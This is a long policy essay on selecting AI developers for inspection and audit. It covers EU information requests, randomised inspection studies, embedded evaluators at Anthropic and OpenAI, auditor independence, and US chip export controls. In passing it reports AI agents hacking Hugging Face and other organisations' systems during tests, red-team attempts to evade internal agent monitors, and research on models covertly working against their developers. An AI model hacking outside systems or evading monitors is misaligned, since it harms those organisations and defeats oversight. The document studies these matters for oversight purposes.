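The European Commission's reason for leaving some providers out follows a policy it had already stated. It had described technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and said that it might use formal powers where these were not sufficient. A provider that has already answered a question is in a different position from one that hasn't, so treating the two differently can be consistent with treating like cases alike. This approach also saves scarce staff time. Before August, only 40 of the AI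 Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

The objection is that private dialogue is itself a form of unequal treatment. A company can be fined for a misleading answer to a formal request, but there seems to be no similar penalty for a misleading remark in an informal meeting. According to Mondaq, a formal request must also state its legal basis, the information required and the deadline. This leaves a record that someone could compare with requests to other companies. A large company with a policy team in Brussels can also keep up a close dialogue much more easily than a start-up in Seoul.

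Later events give the objection some support. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the two companies these requests after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission could reply that its policy worked as intended, since it calls for dialogue first and formal powers if dialogue fails. But both cases were already in the newspapers, and the Office might not know if a less prominent company's answers were equally incomplete.

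The Commission's reason justifies sparing a company from writing the same answer twice, but not leaving it out of the formal request. The AI Office could send identical questions to every provider of a model with systemic risk, and let each one answer by citing documents it has already submitted and confirming in writing that they are accurate and complete. This would add little work for a company in close dialogue, and every provider would face the same penalty for a false answer. Christoph made a similar suggestion in May 2026, writing that asking all signatories of the Code of Practice how they were meeting their commitments would establish a routine baseline.

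The Commission has been more open before. In January 2024, it asked 17 technology companies about researchers' access to data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Cyprus Mail (2024) could list all 17 companies and their shared deadline of 9 February. X, formerly Twitter, was not among them, but the Commission had publicly opened formal proceedings against it the month before, so outsiders could see a likely reason for its absence.

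Virkkunen named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November follow-up, but she also said that other companies had had incidents, and Borak lists Meta among the companies whose models were involved in the summer's hacking incidents. The Commission may have had a good reason to stop at two, such as their incidents being worse. However, both companies had disclosed incidents themselves, and if only companies that disclose incidents get more questions, the others have a reason not to disclose theirs. The Commission could avoid this by asking every advanced developer the same questions about incidents and investigating further where the answers are worrying.

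### Evidence from California and Gujarat

AI audits are too new to show which selection method works best, but economists have run field studies of inspections in other fields. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied California's workplace-safety agency, which randomly selected some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. The study compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and injury costs fell 26%. The study found no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

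The random choice matters because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injuries there would probably fall the next year anyway, since a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one. A regulator that inspects only after incidents therefore can't easily tell whether its inspections do any good.

This is good evidence that an inspection can improve safety at a company nobody particularly suspects. It is weaker evidence for choosing at random from all companies, because the agency had first narrowed the list to dangerous industries. The study compared inspection with no inspection, so it can't show whether experienced officials would have made better choices than random selection.

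Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan came closer to testing that in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on 960 industrial plants. The regulator raised inspections to the legal minimum for a randomly chosen group and continued as before with the rest. Plants in the first group were more than twice as likely to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards.

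But the added inspections did not lead the regulator to find more extreme polluters (plants emitting at least five times the legal limit) or to impose costly penalties more often. The plants complied only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. Officials had already been using their discretion to target the worst plants, and they rarely punished the others severely. The added inspections went to plants regardless of what officials suspected, so they mostly turned up modest violations. Duflo and her colleagues estimate that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with added inspections as in the comparison group.

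The Gujarat study is a strong argument against spending an entire budget on equal numbers of visits. It also shows that more inspections achieve little if penalties don't follow. It does not show that discretion is fair, because it measured pollution and penalties but not favouritism. Officials who know which plants are the worst could still use their discretion to spare a friend's plant.

AI developers differ from both groups in ways that affect the choice. There are only a few dozen of them, if the EU's list of more than 30 companies is a rough guide, so a regulator can check something at every one. A single undeclared training run could also matter more than all the other violations combined, which favours regular inspections of the companies with enough chips for one. But officials in Gujarat had years of experience with the plants they inspected, whereas the AI Office had been enforcing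 its rules for three months when Virkkunen said that it lacked a full picture of the incidents. Its estimates of risk will be poor at first, so choosing a share of inspections at random is more valuable for it than for an experienced regulator.

With so few developers, however, a regulator could not expect to measure the effect of its inspections as precisely as the California study did. A regulator that made a dozen inspections a year would need many years to detect a 9.4% improvement.

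### Twelve inspections for thirty developers

Suppose a regulator covers 30 developers and can carry out 12 inspections a year. An inspection has an 80% chance of finding a violation if there is one.

If the regulator draws 12 of the 30 at random, each developer has a 40% chance of being inspected, and a violator's chance of being found is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. If it instead always inspects the six largest and draws six of the other 24 at random, a large violator has an 80% chance of being found. Each of the others has a 25% chance of being inspected, so a violator among them has a 20% chance of being found.

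Whether this finds more violations overall depends on who commits them.

| Share of the six largest that violate the rules | Share of the other 24 that do | Violations found a year, uniform draw | Violations found a year, six largest always inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 30% | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Concentrating inspections on the largest developers finds more violations only if those developers are more likely to commit them. It may still be right if all developers are equally likely to commit violations, because a violation by a developer with 100,000 chips can do more harm than one by a developer with 5,000. In that case, the regulator should give the greater potential harm as its reason and not imply that large companies are less honest.

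The two methods also deter different developers. Suppose the penalty is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in Illinois, and a developer cares only about money. The expected penalty for a violation is $320,000 under the uniform draw. Under the other method, it is $800,000 for the six largest developers and $200,000 for the rest. A smaller developer that could save $250,000 by falsifying its records would comply under the uniform draw but not under the other method. If it violated the rules for three years, its chance of escaping detection would be 51% under the other method, compared with 31% under the uniform draw.

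Drawing lots is not perfectly even either, because chance differences in how often each of 30 developers is inspected take a long time to average out. After three years of uniform draws, one would expect six or seven developers never to have been inspected and about two to have been inspected every year. Those two would find it hard to believe this was chance unless they could check the draw. The regulator should therefore publish the list and the method in advance, and draw its random numbers from a source it does not control, such as a public lottery result.

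The regulator must also decide how deeply to inspect. Suppose an inspection half as long finds a violation 50% of the time. With the same budget, the regulator could inspect 24 developers, which would raise a violator's chance of being found from 32% to 40%. But the 50% is an average, and a short inspection might find almost every careless error and almost no carefully hidden training run. Similarly, the added inspections in Gujarat found many more ordinary violations but no additional extreme ones. A sensible compromise is to begin every inspection with the same short set of tests and decide in advance which results lead to a longer inspection, such as a single false job record or an unexplained remainder above the permitted amount.

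Frequent inspections matter most where a violation can be completed quickly. A 90-day training run that began the day after an annual inspection would finish about nine months before the next one. Inspectors might still find it in the logs, but too late to stop it. They should therefore make several short visits a year to developers with enough chips for such a run, and could make longer, less frequent visits to the others.

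### A rule that combines the methods

Each method makes up for a weakness in another, so a regulator with 12 inspections could combine them in four steps.

1. *A minimum for all.* Every developer files the same itemised compute report and chip inventory each year and answers the same questions, under the same penalty for false answers. An official reads all 30 sets.
2. *Published risk criteria.* Five inspections go to the developers with the highest risk scores. The regulator calculates the scores from figures that everyone files, such as total compute, unexplained compute, late corrections and past violations.
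3. *A random share.* Five more go to developers drawn from the other 25. The regulator keeps the last two for incidents, complaints and tips, and adds them to a further draw late in the year if it hasn't needed them.
4. *Written reasons for any departure.* An official who skips a developer that the rule selects, or adds one that it doesn't, records why before the inspection begins.

A violator among the top five would have an 80% chance of being found. For the other 25, the chance would be 16%, or about 22% if the two reserved inspections joined the draw. Both figures are well below the 32% of a uniform draw, though the annual filings would reveal some violations that inspections missed. At 16%, the regulator would have to double the penalty to keep the expected penalty the same as under a uniform draw. Reading 30 sets of filings would also take staff time, and if it cost as much as two inspections,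 a regulator on a fixed budget would have to give up the two it held in reserve.

If the regulator publishes its criteria, developers can try to work around them, for example by delaying a correction until after the scoring date. But the regulator ranks the scores, so a developer can't be sure of its place without knowing every other developer's figures. Even if it stays out of the top five, it can still be selected in the draw.

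The criteria should also not penalise developers for reporting incidents. A promptly reported incident could lead to questions without raising the developer's score, while an incident the regulator discovers by other means should raise it considerably. Otherwise, a developer with good monitoring would get more inspections than one that never looks for problems.

The requirement for written reasons would have made the Commission's August decision easier to judge. An official who wanted to leave out a provider because of close dialogue would have had to record which questions the dialogue had answered, what evidence supported the answers, and whether other providers had been offered the same opportunity. The regulator could publish most of these records after the inspections. Reasons that might expose an employee who had reported a violation would have to stay confidential for longer, and someone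 outside the inspection team would need to read them.

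## Appointing auditors and giving them comparable access

From 2028, large frontier developers covered by the Illinois law will choose and pay their own auditors, who may see whatever is "reasonably necessary". The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't define the term. They also find that evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. With wording this loose, one developer could admit six people for four months, another could admit two for a week, and both could claim to have met the same duty.

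In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and giving them access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers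 employee-level access*.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted content.

Evaluators fall into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

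SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has good reason to be careful, because some details could help someone build a weapon, but it could redact those details, as it does with METR. A right to approve the whole review also lets a company suppress a critical one, so readers who see only favourable reviews can't tell whether critical ones were withheld.

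An earlier METR project shows how redaction can work. Between August and October, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying this work was separate from the embedded programme. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

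METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

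METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public risk report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

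An auditor may be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion that readers can't check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. A regulator could reduce the problem by reading the unredacted report, but Illinois will receive only a redacted copy.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blog thezvi quotes the terms at length.

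| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Findings, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, except those about models used only internally |
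| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | Findings as the work progresses, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

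The limits on talking to staff are tighter. Apollo can talk to employees on a list that OpenAI approves in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can independently establish it.

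Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system during part of a training run. If OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo has to find the logs. If it can't get them, it may say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. An engineer who isn't on the approved list would also have to raise the matter with OpenAI's knowledge, which many employees would be afraid to do.

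Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

### Altman's pledge

Several researchers say this programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for an earlier outside investigation until the company fired him, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices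 and commitments.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a way to obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

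The critics are right about the pledge. An employee can read the company's messages and talk to colleagues without asking permission, and these assessors can't. Some critics have a stake in the dispute, since OpenAI fired Korbak and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI and its assessors disclosed the main limits in their own announcements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project is narrower than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI had to write its own terms because the industry has no standards, but that doesn't explain why those terms offer less than Altman had promised.

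OpenAI's terms are less strict in at least one respect. According to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Anthropic does not let METR see model architecture. An auditor investigating how a developer built a model might therefore learn more at OpenAI.

METR's audits also differ in breadth from one developer to another. At Anthropic, its embedded team can examine the company's risks, incidents and practices, while its first project at OpenAI covers a single training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run but can't choose to examine a different one. A second project, on OpenAI's monitoring systems, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

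### How much time auditors get

Good access achieves little if auditors don't have time to use it. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site at first, and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

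The table below compares staff time in several projects, some of them from the list of reviews in METR's *Updates*. It assumes that Apollo's team works full time and counts only on-site time for the Hugging Face investigation.

| Project | People | Length | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | 3 | 6 days | About 4 |
| Test of monitoring systems, Anthropic | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
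| Test of monitoring systems, OpenAI | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| Assessment of research acceleration, Anthropic | About 2.5 | 11 weeks | About 28 |
| Apollo's assessment, OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | About 100 |

The two tests of monitoring systems are the easiest to compare. METR took part in both, and each was a three-week attempt to get around the systems that monitor a company's internal AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. But OpenAI's test had two people, one of them from Redwood Research, while Anthropic's had one person, who tested only some of its systems. If the testers at OpenAI had found twice as many vulnerabilities, the extra person might have been the only reason.

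A regulator could publish the person-weeks spent on every audit, which would cost almost nothing. It could also set a minimum that rises with the developer's compute. A minimum can't guarantee that the time is useful, because a company can spend the first two weeks of an audit arranging the auditors' passwords. Auditors should therefore count the time from the day they receive the access they agreed to.

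### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta have also let METR test their internal models, as part of the same project as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The project covered the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. METR had access to the models' written reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but had no editorial control over that report.

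METR's review is closer to an even audit than the embedded programmes are, because one evaluator asked four competitors about the same risk in the same period. A company could still hide an embarrassing fact by refusing to approve its disclosure. A stronger version would let METR state how much evidence each company had withheld.

Under the White House Accord, Google, Meta and xAI also agreed to hire external auditors. Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not sign it.

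### What auditors see of compute

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, but the company let METR see some of it. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists training compute in each area of development among the data METR received. METR used this data to assess the role of compute, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

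That still falls well short of compute accounting. METR was studying how quickly training compute grew, which doesn't require an inventory of every chip. A company could supply accurate figures for all its declared training and still leave out an entire cluster. As described, neither Anthropic's programme nor OpenAI's amounts to a compute-use audit, because the reported terms do not mention a chip inventory, a complete register of computing jobs or a right to compare the two.

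If Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture covers the number of parameters a model uses on each token, METR could count operations only from the hardware and couldn't compare the result with a count based on the model's design.

Confidentiality is easier to manage in a compute-use audit than in an evaluation audit. An auditor can report that a developer's unexplained compute was below the permitted amount without disclosing its total compute or what its experiments were for. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but a second auditor could repeat the calculation from the same records. An evaluation audit's finding that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer depends much more on judgment.

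### Comparing how deep audits go

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1, their baseline for frontier AI, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. AAL-2, which they recommend for the leading companies, gives auditors more inside access. AAL-4, the highest level, is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

On this scale, Apollo's four-month examination of a few defined claims looks most like AAL-1. METR's position at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, because its staff can look around the company and publish conclusions without its approval. It is far from AAL-4 because METR's staff see Anthropic's data through Anthropic's own hardware and systems, so a company that wanted to mislead them would control much of what they saw.

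A regulator could require the same level for every developer in a similar position, and require the auditor to state which level it reached. That would be clearer than requiring "appropriate" or "reasonably necessary" access. But the levels describe an audit's depth better than they set its scope. An auditor could examine one training run in great depth and learn nothing about the developer's other models, so the audit report should also list the systems, sites and records the auditor did not examine.

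Auditors also need common rules about what they publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), attributes differences in what evaluators disclose partly to their different positions and interests, and sets out principles meant for all of them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

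These proposals could become a legal minimum for all auditors, but developers would lose some control over their secrets. Private interviews, for instance, make it easier for an employee to reveal something dangerous or commercially valuable by mistake. A regulator could punish auditors who leak such information, which seems better than putting a company representative in the room.

### Who chooses and who pays

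CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research does not let staff evaluate a company in which they have a financial interest. These rules deal with ownership, but an auditor may also be lenient because it wants to be hired again.

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Neither company will want a public dispute early in such a large joint effort.

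METR avoids part of this problem because it is funded by donations, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. It took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of research acceleration, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). But METR's work depends on information from companies, and a company that disliked a report could decline to invite it back. METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that this risk hasn't silenced it, though a smaller evaluator with only one client might be more cautious.

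Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't end their stay, which is the difference that matters most for independence.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports their two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. These plants had to have a private auditor measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

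The experiment left that system in place for a comparison group, and changed it for a randomly chosen group of plants in four ways:

1. The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Independent staff measured a random sample of the audited pollution sources again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

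Auditors under the usual system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a measure of how widely emissions vary among plants).

The experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt audits and that a different one can improve both reporting and behaviour. It introduced the first three changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, and a government that adopted only random assignment might not get the full 80%.

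AI companies are also harder to audit than these plants. A plant's auditor knows what to measure at the chimney, and someone else can repeat the measurement with the same instrument. No comparable instrument exists for deciding whether a model would work against its developers. Two competent teams could honestly disagree about this, so paying them for "accuracy" might only encourage each to guess what the other would say.

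Rechecking works much better for compute. Suppose an auditor approves 1,200 job records and 10% of those approvals are false. A second auditor who rechecks 30 of the approvals at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false one. The developer would have to preserve the records, and the second auditor would need the same access as the first.

### If there are only a few qualified auditors

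Staffing may be a smaller obstacle than it appears. If each audit took 28 person-weeks, as METR's assessment of research acceleration did, auditing 30 developers once a year would take 840 person-weeks, or about 18 full-time auditors. At 100 person-weeks each, similar to Apollo's project, it would take about 65 auditors. It is harder to find several organisations that have the expertise, can protect a developer's secrets and have no conflict of interest.

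Conflicts of interest quickly shorten the list of possible auditors. Accenture would be a poor choice to audit one of Anthropic's competitors while it has a $1 billion plan with Anthropic. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation. A regulator could hardly assign Hugging Face to audit OpenAI, though, because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

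Even with only two eligible auditors, a random draw would stop the developer from choosing the more lenient one. Before the draw, the regulator should publish the eligible auditors and its reasons for excluding others. Otherwise, developers could invent conflicts of interest to exclude an auditor they feared. The regulator could assign each auditor for three years instead of one, so the auditor wouldn't have to learn a new company's systems every year. But the auditor and developer might become too friendly, so a different auditor should do the rechecks.

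Having a single organisation audit every developer would make the results easier to compare. But that organisation would hold every developer's secrets, and its mistakes would affect every audit. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to every frontier developer would be a much more attractive target.

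Central payment is easier to apply to compute audits than random assignment, because it works even when only one suitable auditor exists. The government could pay the auditors from a levy on developers. If the three invented developers from the beginning split a $10 million levy equally, each would pay $3.3 million. If they paid in proportion to their yearly compute, Halden would pay $7.9 million, Sorrel $2 million and Pell $160,000.

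A levy based on compute gives developers another reason to underreport their compute, although auditors would be checking that figure anyway. The law should set the levy in advance and make it compulsory. Otherwise Halden, which supplies almost four-fifths of the money, could threaten to withhold its share after an unfavourable audit.

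## Auditing across borders

A government can make rules for its own companies wherever they operate, and for foreign companies that sell to its people. But it can't send inspectors into another country without that country's consent. So the country that inspected Sorrel, the hypothetical developer that trains its models abroad, had to rely on video calls and the developer's own logs.

### What each government can compel

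Suppose another invented developer, Tarrant, has its head office in Canada, trains its models in a rented data centre in Malaysia, and sells them in the EU. The data centre belongs to a US cloud company and uses American-designed chips. Canada, Malaysia, the EU and the US can each exert some control over Tarrant if they pass the necessary laws.

| Means | Who has it | What it can compel | Where it stops |
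|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Canada | Head-office records, interviews with staff, fines | The door of the data centre |
| Market access | The EU | Documents, tests of the model, withdrawal from sale | Models that Tarrant doesn't sell there |
| Control of the cloud provider | Malaysia and the US | Customer records, and in Malaysia entry to the site | Tarrant's work with other providers |
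| Control of chip exports | The US | Checks on the chips as a condition of supply | Chips made without US technology |
| Treaty | Every country that joins | Whatever inspections the members agree to | Countries that stay out or leave |

The EU's leverage over Tarrant depends on how much Tarrant earns there. Tarrant will probably hand over its training records if it makes 30% of its sales in the EU, but it might leave the market if it makes only 2%. Even with the records, the EU can't go to Malaysia to check them against the machines.

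Malaysia can inspect its data centres, but a country that wants more of them may not want to be known for inspecting them. Still, its trade minister has taken a first step by saying that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia could use those figures to estimate a site's computing capacity, but not to identify who is using it.

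The US can put pressure on the data centre's American owner. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores that data. This power is meant for criminal investigations, so it would be a poor basis for a yearly audit. It can also leave a provider unable to obey both US law and the law of the country where the data is stored. China, for example, prohibits companies from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without its approval.

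Tarrant could therefore face several partial audits, each with its own counting rule, while a developer with its offices, computers and customers in one country faces one complete audit. Although the cross-border developer has more paperwork, auditors can overlook it more easily.

### How the United States checks chips abroad

The United States has the most developed cross-border checks. BIS, the US export-control agency, requires licences to export advanced AI chips to some countries. Its officials can then visit a buyer to check that the chips are at the location specified in the licence. Foreign officials have no similar right to inspect chips in the United States.

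Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy the most advanced chips under these controls still appeared to be free to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule changed this on 19 November 2026. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

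A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, these would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold for a single model. But the US threshold applies to computing speed, not total computing, so a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips for a day would exceed it, while one that rents 700 for two years would not, although the second could do about 500 times as much computing.

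Private companies have to do much of the checking. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers chips that are already installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre may need authorisation simply because it takes on a different customer.

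The restriction on renting has no exception for data centres run by American companies, but a separate part of the rule favours them. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A Malaysian company's data centre in Kuala Lumpur would therefore need a licence to buy chips that an American company's data centre there could buy without one, even if both served the same customers.

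The new rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this kind of authority but has not become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS can legally impose every part of the rule. BIS maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice.

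BIS also has few people to do the checking, with only about a dozen export-control officers stationed abroad in 2024. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the gap. They suggest accrediting private auditors, but no such system exists yet. They also point out that most foreign data centres do not have to keep inventory logs for BIS, so an inspector may know how many chips a company has received over the years but not how many should be in the building. Visits can also fail if inspectors are deceived, and a 2026 indictment alleges that suspected smugglers did this.

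BIS still needs the host government's cooperation for a visit, but it can penalize companies whose governments refuse. Under a 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list that makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most controlled American goods.

### The Chip Security Act

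Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one. The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions on renting chips abroad.

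Tracking can be as simple as having a server in a known place send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective once chips are running, but it reveals little while they are in a warehouse.

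The industry's position on whether chips can be tracked has shifted. In March Nvidia's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use software that can track the chips for US government audits.

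The Act may leave officials a lot of room for uneven treatment. Infobae lists site inspections and sworn company statements as alternatives to tracking signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) says the Commerce Department would choose among the mechanisms. The department could accept a signed statement from one country's data centres and demand inspections in another's. Rehman also objects that the Act mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random, so a company might have time to move its chips before an audit. She says she has no legal training, and she was reading the version that a House committee passed in March, but the words she quotes support her.

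### The argument over checking only some countries

BIS (2026) justifies its rule on security grounds, saying that data centres in third countries should not become a way around existing restrictions. More broadly, the argument is that inspectors should spend their time where the danger is. The US government does not expect Canada to use AI against it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, argues that a technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. On this view, a country's relations with the US are a legitimate reason to check China but not Canada.

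The restricted countries object that the rule depends on where a company is based rather than how it behaves. China's government has long called the chip controls an abuse. If a Chinese company rents 800 chips to read medical scans, its supplier needs a licence, though systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. An American company can rent 100,000 chips for almost any purpose. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 also involved American developers, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

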